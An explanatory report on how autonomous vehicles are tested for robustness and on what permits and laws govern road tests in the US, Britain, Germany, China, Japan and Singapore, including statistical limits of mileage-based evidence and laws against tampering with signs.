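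Critics said Dongchedi had tested different models at different speeds and following distances, and some alleged that testers had interfered with cars or blocked their sensors. Dongchedi replied that conditions were standardised and that the results described only the scenarios tested. It also said it had not intended a ranking, though many viewers treated the results as one.

Testing each car only once per scenario is a problem even if every condition was identical. One pass shows, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails less than 95% of the time in that scenario. Two identical cars that each succeed half the time would, on average, get different results in half of the scenarios. Chance could therefore explain why the two Teslas failed different tests, or why Aito's cheaper M7 passed two of five while its M8 passed one of six. The failures are more informative than the ranking, because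 one crash proves that a car can crash in that situation.

On the day Dongchedi released the video, Wang Qiang, a traffic official at the Ministry of Public Security, said that every "intelligent driving" system on sale in China was driver assistance and that drivers remained responsible. Three weeks later, regulators published draft rules on recalls, production and marketing, as Cheng (2025) reported in *China drafts rules to curb exaggerated marketing of assisted driving features*. In 2026 they issued a mandatory safety standard for driver assistance that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Regulators had already tightened their scrutiny after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car in March 2025, though the trial may have added pressure.

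Later that year, the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute ran a larger official trial. The institute tested more than 40 models in over 50 scenarios and thousands of runs, and concluded that the technology had improved significantly overall, according to GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025).

### Who can get hold of a vehicle?

Outsiders can run trials like Dongchedi's because the cars are on sale. The European safety programme Euro NCAP rated the assisted driving of nine consumer cars in *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has added four driver-assistance tests to its consumer ratings.

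Driverless cars are much harder to obtain. Robotaxi companies generally sell rides and keep the cars, so a researcher can ride in one but can't take it to a track, cover its camera with mud or read its internal data. Independent tests usually depend on open-source driving software or a company's cooperation. Fremont's team, for example, included engineers from LG Electronics and staff from the AAA branch that ran GoMentum. AAA also tried out its safety criteria on a Torc Robotics vehicle, as Transport Topics reported in *AAA Acquires Nation's Largest Autonomous Vehicle Test Site*.

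Access to tracks is improving faster than access to vehicles. The University of Michigan's *$5M to enable remote, next-generation autonomous vehicle testing at Mcity* describes a $5.1 million project, funded by the National Science Foundation, to combine Mcity's real track with virtual surroundings and open it to remote users. Mcity has since launched the remote programme, which helps researchers who lack a track but doesn't give them access to a robotaxi company's software.

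Companies that test on tracks seldom publish the results. Mcity has promised its users complete confidentiality, and Ann Arbor SPARK describes the work at the American Center for Mobility as confidential too. The customer handbook of the proving ground NTC (2025) requires visitors to be on a list of expected arrivals and to show a badge whenever they leave or return. Companies have understandable reasons for secrecy, since a test can reveal an unreleased product to competitors and a recorded failure could become evidence in a lawsuit. A few failed runs can also quickly bring a brand bad publicity, as the reaction to Dongchedi's trial showed. But secrecy makes published successes hard to interpret. If a company releases a video of its van stopping at a snow-covered sign, outsiders can't tell whether the van succeeded every time or once in ten attempts.

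## What permission does a road test need in the United States?

The delivery van's developer deals with two levels of government to take it from a track to a public road in the United States. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for the vehicle itself, such as how its brakes, lamps and airbags must perform. The states register vehicles, license drivers, write traffic laws and decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on their roads.

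Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal vehicle standards and do not need a federal permit to do so. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. This system led to a dispute over Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, because its cars have no steering wheel or pedals. InsideEVs reports that Zoox certified the cars in June 2022 and that NHTSA's inspection later found "multiple noncompliances". In a letter to the agency, Zoox defended its certification as reasonable but acknowledged NHTSA's position that even a car with no human driver needs hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors.

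No federal standard sets a minimum for how well software drives, so a developer that buys a certified van and keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can test it on the road without federal permission, even if the software is untried. Most robotaxis and automated heavy trucks now on US roads need no federal permission for the same reason, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Waymo's current fleet is among them, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

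### A van without a steering wheel

A developer that wants to test a van without a steering wheel can put it on the road legally in three ways.

| Legal route | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's testing allowance | Makers that had already sold certified vehicles in the US by December 2015 | Testing without applying to NHTSA, if the maker agrees not to sell the vehicles afterwards |
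| Research exemption (section 30114) | Any company whose application NHTSA approves | Research, demonstrations and similar uses, but not commercial service |
| Commercial exemption (Part 555) | Any maker whose application NHTSA approves after public comment | Sale or paid service, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year |

Congress created the testing allowance in the FAST Act, a transport law of December 2015. The law fixes the qualifying date, so Ford and Tesla can use the allowance, but a newer company such as Zoox cannot.

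Newer companies can apply for a research exemption instead. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles this way between 2016 and 2025, for over 360 projects in 31 states. Until April 2025, NHTSA granted these exemptions only to imported vehicles, which put companies that built their prototypes in the United States at a disadvantage. Zoox received the first exemption for American-built automated vehicles in August 2025. It covered only the individual vehicles NHTSA listed, banned paid rides, and required Zoox to ask again before adding another vehicle, even one of the same model. These conditions would not hinder a robustness test much, since it usually needs only a few vehicles and no paying customers.

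A commercial exemption takes more work. The maker must show, for example, that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced the first such exemption for an automated vehicle that carries passengers, again for Zoox. It lasts two years and covers parts of eight standards: those for defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, window glass and two kinds of occupant protection (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops (Carrier Management, 2026), and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

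NHTSA could compare the car's brakes and windows with those of a compliant car, but the agency acknowledged in its decision that it has no performance requirements for automated driving (Axios, *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, 2026). Shortly before the exemption, Zoox had recalled the software in all 105 of its cars on public roads because one of them had struggled in heavy smoke, a problem that none of the eight standards would have tested for.

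NHTSA asks applicants for commercial exemptions about their software, according to Sidley's summary of its guidance. It requests a safety case, a record of previous testing, and details of what the vehicle can perceive and how it handles emergencies. Applicants choose which tests to run and describe, and the guidance doesn't require the vehicle to pass any particular test.

### Changes in Washington

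NHTSA is rewriting its standards so that fewer driverless vehicles need exemptions. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reports that the agency proposed changes to the lighting standard on October 23, 2026. The changes would let makers add optional blue-green lamps to show that software is driving, and leave out manual controls that a driverless vehicle does not need, according to *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). The public had until November 25 to comment.

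Earlier in 2026, NHTSA had proposed similar changes for gear displays, wipers, defrosters, tyre labels and brakes. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* suggests that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once the agency has finished these changes. Testing a van without a steering wheel would then involve much the same legal requirements as testing one with a steering wheel.

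Congress has not passed a law dedicated to the safety of automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the bill would set safety standards, override state laws and let manufacturers omit manual controls. A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, one of the bill's two original sponsors, had withdrawn her support and voted against it, though she still expected Congress to agree on a law eventually.

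A large transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would create a federal framework for automated commercial trucks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A House committee has approved it, but as of November 18 campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon it (Wilson, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

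### Reporting crashes

Once the van is on a public road, its developer may have to report crashes to NHTSA under the agency's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order applies to the companies it names and covers certain crashes involving automated driving systems or the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. Before the order, NHTSA often learned of such crashes from the news.

NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025, dropping types of crash that had rarely led to follow-up. Between then and the end of the year, it received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, the agency's enquiries to companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

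NHTSA learns little about robustness tests from the order, which covers only crashes on public roads. A developer need not report that its van hit a dummy on a track, or that the van drove past a snow-covered stop sign on a public street and hit nothing.

### California's three stages

States can require more, as California does. On April 28, 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that it calls the most comprehensive in the country (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A developer must go through three stages in order, with a separate permit for each.

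In the first stage, a safety driver must sit in the van and watch the road, the vehicle and the automated driving system. In the second stage, the van drives without a safety driver. In the third stage, the developer may use it commercially, but a robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

In each of the two testing stages, the developer must complete 50,000 miles with light vehicles, or 500,000 miles with vehicles that weigh at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) fully loaded, before moving on. A developer therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before using light vans commercially, and at least a million for heavy trucks. The law firm Covington adds that 200,000 of the million truck miles must be in California.

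The developer must also submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that no single safety standard exists for automated driving systems, so it lets developers choose their standards and methods and asks them to explain the choice. Developers must describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but they don't have to submit all the evidence, because it can be "highly technical and voluminous".

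The DMV then judges the safety case and may consult outside experts. Before it allows commercial use, it must be satisfied that the developer's testing shows no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. Covington points out that the rules do not define this phrase. The DMV could therefore refuse a permit to a developer with no evidence about snow or dirty cameras, but the developer can't know in advance how much evidence would be enough.

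California has also changed what companies must report from tests with a safety driver. Companies used to report every disengagement, meaning every time someone switched off the automated driving mode. The DMV dropped this requirement because many disengagements were routine or precautionary and gave little insight into safety. Companies now report a takeover only if a malfunction or degradation has stopped the system from driving reliably.

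The old figures measured safety poorly because a cautious safety driver made the software look worse. But the new definition may miss some robustness failures. If the safety driver takes over because mud blocks the camera, that seems to count as degradation. A developer could argue that nothing malfunctioned, however, when the camera works but the software fails to recognise a half-covered sign. The other new reports, on hard braking and stranded vehicles, would not cover the missed sign if the safety driver stopped the van gently.

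### What can 50,000 miles prove?

The mileage requirement sets a distance, not a maximum number of crashes. Suppose, generously, that the van completes it without a crash. The zero-failure formula gives the highest crash rate that would still be consistent with this record at 95% confidence:

r = 2.996 / 50,000 ≈ 0.00006 per mile

The test has then shown only that the van crashes less than once in about 16,700 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, based on the rate Kalra and Paddock used.

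| Miles without a crash | What they show at 95% confidence | Highest possible rate, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (one stage, light) | Less than one crash in 16,700 miles | 32 times |
| 100,000 (both stages, light) | Less than one in 33,400 | 16 times |
| 500,000 (one stage, heavy) | Less than one in 167,000 | 3.2 times |
| 1,000,000 (both stages, heavy) | Less than one in 334,000 | 1.6 times |

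The rows that combine both stages are too favourable, because a safety driver may have prevented crashes in the first stage. The comparison is also rough for trucks, which do more of their driving on motorways than the average vehicle.

A dangerous van could pass, because even one that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. The test is long enough to expose only a much worse system, such as Autoware.Universe, which would crash about 150 times in that distance at the rate Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated.

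The same record is even weaker evidence about particular conditions. If 1% of the miles were driven in fog, it shows only that the van crashes in fog less than once every 167 miles.

The requirement makes more sense as a minimum of experience than as proof of safety. It keeps developers from going straight from the laboratory to driverless operation, and it produces operating data. The DMV says it will review these data together with the safety case to evaluate whether a system can drive safely. Requiring ten times as many miles for trucks is also reasonable in principle, since a heavy truck does more damage in a crash, but even a million miles would not show that a truck drives as safely as a human.

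The requirement is harder for small companies to meet. Waymo's whole fleet drives four million miles a week, so it covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. A start-up with two vans, each averaging 25 mph for eight hours a day, would need 125 days for each stage. Neither company would have to drive any of those miles in snow unless the DMV asked for evidence about snow.

### Do the rules discourage fixes?

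A developer that changes its operation may need a modified permit from the DMV. Covington counts seven kinds of change that require one, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. Each modification adds requirements for mileage, the safety case and paperwork.

If engineers discover that the van overlooks snow-covered signs, they could stop it from driving in snow while they retrain the software. Requiring DMV approval for that restriction would delay the safest immediate response. It would be better to let developers restrict their operations at once and require approval only for expanding them. The name of one form, the "Driverless Testing Operational Parameters Modification Application", suggests that the DMV is mainly concerned with where, when and how vehicles operate, rather than with every software repair.

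Exempting repairs would avoid discouraging them, but the permit would then be based partly on miles driven with older software. A short set of tests of what the update changed would give the DMV more useful evidence than another 50,000 miles, especially if the tests also checked whether the repair had caused new failures elsewhere.

After granting a permit, the DMV can still limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather in which its vehicles drive. It can also suspend a permit over an "imminent hazard", the phrase it used in November when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. These powers let the DMV respond to a weakness that the test miles missed, but only after someone has noticed it on the road.

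### Heavy trucks and the Teamsters' suit

Until April 2026, California banned road tests of automated vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. In August it issued the first heavy-truck permits to Aurora Innovation and Kodiak AI, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). Both companies must keep a safety driver behind the wheel. Their trucks may use roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between destinations.

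Kodiak began with a handful of trucks, mostly around its office in Mountain View. A company running five trucks for eight hours a day at an average of 50 mph would need 250 days to drive 500,000 miles. In California, companies can reach the required total sooner by counting miles driven in other states, since only a fifth has to be driven in the state.

On August 5, days before the DMV granted those permits, the union Teamsters California asked a court in Alameda County to repeal the regulations. The union argues that the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks and failed to properly weigh the danger to other road users. The economic argument concerns how the DMV made the rules, so the union could win on it without showing that the trucks are unsafe.

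When the California DMV adopted the rules, it said that they followed extensive public comment and strengthened safety and accountability. In its statement of reasons, it said it had kept the restriction on slow local roads because residential streets, school zones and city centres are complex places to drive. But it dropped a proposal to make companies submit every route in advance, after companies objected that the lists would be hard to maintain as their operations grew.

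### Lighter rules elsewhere

Arizona requires much less. Under a 2021 state law, a company that wants to operate without a human driver must submit a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that, among other things, its vehicles can obey traffic laws and reach a safe condition if the system fails. The law sets no minimum mileage. Texas required no special permit for driverless vehicles until a 2025 law introduced state authorisation for commercial ones. That authorisation also relies largely on the company's own statements.

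Nevada limits how many vehicles a robotaxi service can run. In August 2026 it approved up to 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and up to 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari during their first 12 months, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). The companies need approval to change their operating conditions or service area. As in California, this requirement may slow down safety fixes.

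As of November 2026, Virginia had no specific law on testing or deploying automated vehicles. All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026) quotes the state's association of counties as saying that automated vehicles are "not expressly prohibited", but that nobody has defined who oversees them or what insurance they need. Waymo has already mapped roads in northern Virginia with humans driving. In August, a group of state legislators recommended a phased pilot programme under the state's motor vehicle department. The legislature meets again in January 2027.

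US law is a modest obstacle to ordinary road testing of a certified van with a safety driver. The developer needs a permit in California but little or no special permission in Arizona or Virginia. The "severe" legal limits that Naziri and colleagues describe apply more plausibly to a van with no steering wheel or no safety driver, and even then the developer can often choose a more permissive state. This freedom has a disadvantage for robustness testing, because the choice of state also determines the weather the van is tested in. A van tested only in Phoenix may meet every local requirement without encountering snow.

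### Does any of these rules require a robustness test?

None of these federal or state rules prescribes a robustness test, such as recording how a vehicle responds when snow covers a stop sign, there is mud on a camera or a sensor is disabled. California comes closest because its DMV can reject a safety case that lacks convincing evidence, but the developer proposes the evidence.

In March 2026, NHTSA started the process of writing the first federal performance requirements for automated driving, which could lead to a federal test of these systems. The Office of Management and Budget's federal rulemaking agenda describes an early stage in which NHTSA would ask the public how to assess them. The agency expects to identify which driving skills need testing and to use tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable.

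Those conditions are easier to meet with a brake test than with a robustness test. NHTSA can specify a dry road, a speed and a stopping distance, and any manufacturer can repeat the test. Natural snow covers a sign differently each time, so a test that relied on it could not be repeated exactly. The agency could instead specify a printed sign with a fixed white patch, but developers could then train their software on that patch, and passing would be weak evidence that the software can handle real snow. Choosing the patch at random from a published range would make such training harder and keep the procedure objective. NHTSA would still have to show that every version of the test is fair.

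A federal test is probably years away. NHTSA is paying for a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the new standards, which it announced only in July 2026. A month earlier, according to the law firm Crowell, it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. NHTSA told Reason that even when the standards exist, it intends to let developers certify their own vehicles, as manufacturers already do for brakes and lamps.

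## What permission does a road test need in Europe and Asia?

A developer who takes the delivery van abroad needs to know who may test, what they must show first, who must be in the vehicle or watching it, who is liable for a crash, and what they must report. The answers depend mostly on whether a human stays ready to take over. If a human does, Britain and Japan generally allow the test without a special permit, while Germany, China and Singapore require approval first.

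| Country | Permission for a supervised test | What the developer must show first | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | A safety case, which the government expects but does not approve | A safety driver, on board or remote |
| Germany | Federal test permit | That someone on site can override the system, among other things | A person on site |
| China | City permit | Closed-track results and insurance | A test driver on board |
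| Japan | None with a driver on board, police permission with a remote one | For a remote test, a safety plan and a safe drive | A driver, on board or remote |
| Singapore | Authorisation from the transport authority | A pass on a closed circuit | A safety driver on board |

### Britain with a safety driver

The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) lists three legal conditions for a British road test: a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver who is "ready, able, and willing to resume control". The driver can be outside the vehicle if the remote link is as safe as having a driver inside. The department revised the code in June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety-driver requirements, as recorded in the update history of its *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). A vehicle that breaks construction rules also needs an exemption called a vehicle special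 order, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling*.

Much of the rest of the code is advice, but a court may consider a developer's failure to follow it when deciding liability. The safety driver is responsible for safe operation even while the software drives. Developers should write a safety case, publish a shortened version, and test in simulation and on a track before using public roads. They should talk to the police and the road authorities beforehand and report serious incidents to the police.

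The code recommends recording the van's speed, braking, software version and any human intervention at least ten times a second. For a crash, it suggests 50 records a second, from 30 seconds before the event to 15 seconds after. At that rate, a van travelling at 30 mph moves about 27 centimetres between records, so investigators could tell fairly precisely where it began to brake.

The code also warns developers not to rely on public trials to cover the full range of situations their software must handle. This is sensible advice for robustness, but officials do not check before a supervised trial whether the developer has followed it.

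### Britain without one

Tests without a safety driver face much closer scrutiny. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires a special order for any rules the vehicle cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The transport secretary must also list the vehicle as capable of driving itself. A passenger service also needs a permit under Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, and local licensing authorities can block the permit by refusing consent. The delivery van would not need this permit because it carries no passengers.

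To get the special order, the developer must show that the van is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Officials audit the developer's procedures, assess its safety case and then run spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation to check the evidence. The developer must report certain incidents within 24 hours and follow up within 30 days. It must also notify the authorities before making certain software changes. If the van crashes while driving itself, a 2018 law makes its insurer liable to the victims, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

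These rules favour vans that still have ordinary controls. The department thinks designs without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get vehicle approval, because it has not yet adapted the approval rules to them.

From 22 May 2026, operators could apply for the passenger permits to run pilots, according to Zenzic (2026), which coordinates Britain's test sites. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026) reports that permits can last up to five years, but the first will run for about 12 to 18 months.

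London's first "robotaxi" service used ordinary private hire licences instead of this route. On 3 September, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in self-driving cars supervised by a licensed driver. Transport for London (TfL) had issued the cars' licences, which legally require a driver, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). TfL approved up to 15 cars for one year, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). At the launch, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process. The cars still carried drivers on 1 November, according to *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (EconoTimes, 2026).

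TfL has promised guidance on when it will consent to driverless services but has given no publication date. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) urges TfL to scrutinise the operators' safety claims, which rest on studies in US cities. The committee was not convinced that those results would hold on London's complex roads. Its doubt is reasonable, because road layouts, signs and other drivers' habits all change at once in a new city.

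The remaining parts of the 2024 Act are due to take effect in late 2027. The committee wants TfL to gain the power to issue and withdraw permits itself when they do.

### Germany's test permit

German law treats testing and regular operation separately. Section 1i of the Road Traffic Act covers testing, and sections 1d to 1h cover regular driverless operation, according to *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* (Kleemann and Arzt, 2021). The Bundesregierung's 2021 proposal for the current law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, described road tests of driverless vehicles as already possible and aimed to add regular operation.

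Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) issues the test permits. One condition is that someone must be able to switch the system off at any time and override it on site. Fischer (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, explains that this is difficult for U-Shift, a driverless electric platform that carries interchangeable bodies, because it has no driver's position from which someone could override it. Fischer proposes testing a version with a driver's workstation added.

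This is a better example of the "severe" legal limits that Naziri and colleagues describe than anything in the British code. The permit condition affects which machine the engineers can test, and a vehicle with a workstation may differ in weight and sensor position from the one they intend to build. The industry association Bitkom made a related complaint in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that, in practice, German test permits still require someone to be physically present the whole time. This requirement protects the public during early tests, but it also prevents developers from using a test permit to find out how the vehicle and its remote supervisors cope when nobody is present.

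Regular operation allows remote supervision but requires far more evidence. The KBA must approve the vehicle, and a second authority, usually a state one, must approve the area where it will drive. The main rules are in a federal transport ministry regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). Manufacturers must submit a catalogue of test scenarios and declare that the vehicle will still meet the technical requirements as its components age and wear. They must also prove that the vehicle can safely handle environmental conditions that may occur in its area but that tests cannot reproduce.

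Those rules come unusually close to requiring evidence of robustness. If the van is to operate in Munich, its manufacturer could not leave out heavy snow merely because no track could produce it on demand. The manufacturer would have to support its claim about snow in some other way, probably with simulation and recorded drives, and the KBA would have to decide whether that evidence was convincing. The authority assessing the operating area, however, disregards unforeseeable circumstances. Snow in Munich is foreseeable, but it is harder to say whether that is true of other hazards, such as a mattress on the road.

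In Germany, a vehicle's registered keeper is liable for damage even without being at fault, while a human driver is liable only if at fault, according to a research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament. A company testing its own van would normally be its keeper, so it would have to pay for damage even if nobody proved that the software was at fault. In regular operation, the KBA can demand documents from manufacturers and access to their software and algorithms.

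### From Munich to Salzburg

If the developer drives the test van from Munich to Salzburg to find snow, its German test permit stops being valid at the Austrian border. EU law lets a manufacturer sell a vehicle throughout the union once one member state has approved its design, but a prototype under test usually doesn't have that approval yet. National law also determines who counts as the driver, who pays after a crash and which roads a tester may use.

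The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since 2022, an amendment has let an automated driving system satisfy that requirement, but only in a country whose national rules it complies with.

An older guide by Gheraibia, Kilvington and Alexander, *Identifying applicable rules and regulations*, shows how much the rules can differ between countries. Poland required signs telling people a test was under way, and Hungary wanted tests on a closed site first. Belgium could hold the driver liable for something the automated system did. The Netherlands changed its law in 2018 to allow tests with nobody on board. Some of these details have probably changed, but a developer would still have to check each country separately.

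Regional authorities can add another step. Under the Austrian test rules published on gesetzefinden.at, anyone testing on minor roads must tell the provincial governor at least a month ahead which functions they will test, on which roads, when and with which vehicles. The governor then has a month to raise concerns, which the tester must take into account. A month's notice is manageable for a long trial, but it makes it hard to arrange tests around a snowstorm.

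Germany's KBA can accept another EU country's approval of a driverless vehicle for regular operation if it was granted under equivalent standards, but the operator still needs permission for the operating area. A similar rule for test permits would remove much of the duplicated work. In its March 2025 action plan for the car industry, the European Commission promised at least three large cross-border test beds, starting in 2026, and more consistent testing rules. The plan did not create an EU test permit or override national traffic law.

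### China's cities and national pilots

Chinese cities issue test permits under national rules that three ministries published in 2021. The tester must be a company registered in China, show results from closed-track tests and carry at least 5 million yuan of accident insurance for each vehicle. A trained driver must normally be ready to take over. The police handle traffic violations under ordinary road law, usually by penalising that driver. The company must report a death or serious injury to the authorities within 24 hours.

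In October 2026, Volkswagen obtained a permit to test level 3 automation in Hefei, according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). Level 3 still relies on a backup driver. The permit lets Volkswagen collect data in real traffic on a large scale, and the company wants the technology ready by 2027. The permit covers only Hefei, so Volkswagen would need separate permission to test in Harbin, where winters are much harsher. The national rules encourage cities to accept each other's test results, so Volkswagen should at least not have to repeat the track tests.

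A city permit lets a company test a system that is still under development, while China's national pilots cover production models. In December 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave conditional approval to two electric cars with level 3 systems, one from Changan on selected roads in Chongqing and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand in Beijing. A second batch is under way, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). From July 2027, vehicles with level 3 or level 4 systems will also have to meet a mandatory national safety standard.

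### Japan's police permission

In Japan, the police have the main role in approving road tests. Under the National Police Agency's 2016 guidelines, a developer can test on public roads without special permission if the vehicle meets the safety standards and a driver sits inside, ready to take over. If the driver is remote, or the vehicle lacks ordinary controls, the developer must ask the local police station for permission to use the road. The police look at the route, the safety plan and the remote link, and check that the vehicle can drive the route safely. The remote operator is legally the driver and has a driver's duties.

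Since April 2023, a separate system has allowed services that legally have no driver. The operator submits a plan to the prefecture's public safety commission and appoints a supervisor. The supervisor does not drive and may watch remotely, but after a crash must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene.

The first service to get this permission, in May 2023, used small carts on a quiet path in the town of Eiheiji. The operating conditions were very easy, since the carts travelled at about 12 km/h and the path followed a disused railway line. In October of that year, one of the carts hit an unattended bicycle at the side of the path. Investigators attributed the collision to gaps in the images used to train the recognition software, and the service did not resume until March 2024. Restricting the speed and route kept the damage small but did not ensure that the software would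 recognise the bicycle.

### Singapore's driving test

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) allows more testing on public roads as a vehicle passes harder assessments. The vehicle must pass the first, Milestone 1, on a closed circuit before it can drive on public roads. It then drives on approved roads with a safety driver. The tester must either have liability insurance or deposit at least S$1.5 million. The tester must also fit a data recorder and report accidents to the LTA.

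The circuit opened in 2017 at a test centre run by Nanyang Technological University. It has traffic lights, a bus stop, a rain simulator and a section that staff can flood. Officials have no reason to test for snow, but the circuit lets them see how a vehicle behaves in heavy rain, which is common in Singapore and which a developer in Phoenix might wait months for.

### Miles, safety cases and driving tests

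Singapore grants its first permission on the basis of demonstrated skill, while Britain's driverless pilots rely mainly on a safety case. California asks for both a safety case and a minimum number of test miles. The example of the snow-covered stop sign shows how much a regulator can learn from each kind of evidence.

Suppose the van ignores one snow-covered stop sign in ten, and in ordinary driving it meets such a sign once every 10,000 miles. In 50,000 miles, the distance California requires for each stage of testing light vehicles, it would meet about five. The chance that it stops at all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the fault would probably go unnoticed. Five staged approaches on a track would reveal as much about that fault in about an hour. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, an examiner would need 29 approaches, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. On the road, that would take about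 290,000 miles.

A staged test finds problems much more efficiently, but only those the examiner thought of. Driving many miles also exposes a vehicle to situations nobody planned, such as the unattended bicycle at Eiheiji. A single pass in a staged test also proves little, as in Dongchedi's trial. If a test has 20 tasks and the van fails each one 5% of the time, it has a 36% chance of passing them all on the first attempt (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

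Driving tests work reasonably well for people because an examiner can assume that someone who stops at a clean stop sign will probably recognise one with snow on it. But a neural network may handle every sign on the test circuit and fail on one that looks only slightly different to a human, so a driving test for software needs more variation than one for people.

A safety case can combine track results, road miles and simulation, and it can address conditions that nobody can stage. It is therefore the most suitable basis for a decision about robustness, but also the easiest to get wrong, because the developer chooses the evidence and the regulator may lack the expertise to notice what is missing. Britain's spot tests are a useful safeguard. If officials choose the tests after reading the safety case, they can test its weakest claim, for example by covering a stop sign with snow and checking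 whether the van stops.

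## What laws restrict deliberately provoking a failure?

The permits described in the last two sections let a developer drive the van, but not alter what it encounters on the road. Road authorities control the signs, a separate regulator controls radio signals, and a manufacturer usually controls the software in its cars. A test meant to provoke a failure may need permission from several bodies, and a private company can't get permission for some tests at all.

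| What the tester interferes with | On a US public road | On a private track | How clear the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official road sign | Banned without lawful authority | Allowed, because the track's signs are not official ones | Clear |
| Satellite-navigation signals | Banned | Banned, unless the signals stay inside cables or a shielded room | Clear |
| The van's own sensors, using a laser | No specific federal ban, but illegal if it endangers people | Allowed if it endangers nobody | Largely untested |
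| A car's locked software | Allowed for some security research | The same | Partly unclear |

On a track, the developer can freely put mud on the van's camera because this doesn't interfere with anyone else's property. On a public road, the van must still be roadworthy and meet its permit conditions.

### Altered signs

California's Vehicle Code section 21464 bars anyone without lawful authority from defacing an official sign or attaching "any material or substance" to it. A wilful violation that hurts nobody can still bring a fine of up to $5,000. If the violation injures or kills someone, the fine is $5,000 to $10,000 and the offender can also be jailed. The section has no exception for research.

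Packing snow onto a stop sign would probably count as attaching a substance, but a tester may drive past a sign that a storm has covered, even though the camera would record much the same image. Testers therefore have a legal reason to wait for bad weather rather than simulate it.

*Vehicle Code section 21465* bans imitation signs and anything that hides an official sign, including a board held in front of it, on or in view of a highway. A fake sign on private land could break this rule if drivers on a nearby highway can see it. Section 21464 also covers devices that change traffic lights, so a tester needs approval from the state or local authority to make a light turn red early. Other states have similar laws. New York's, as published by the State Senate, explicitly bans covering a sign.

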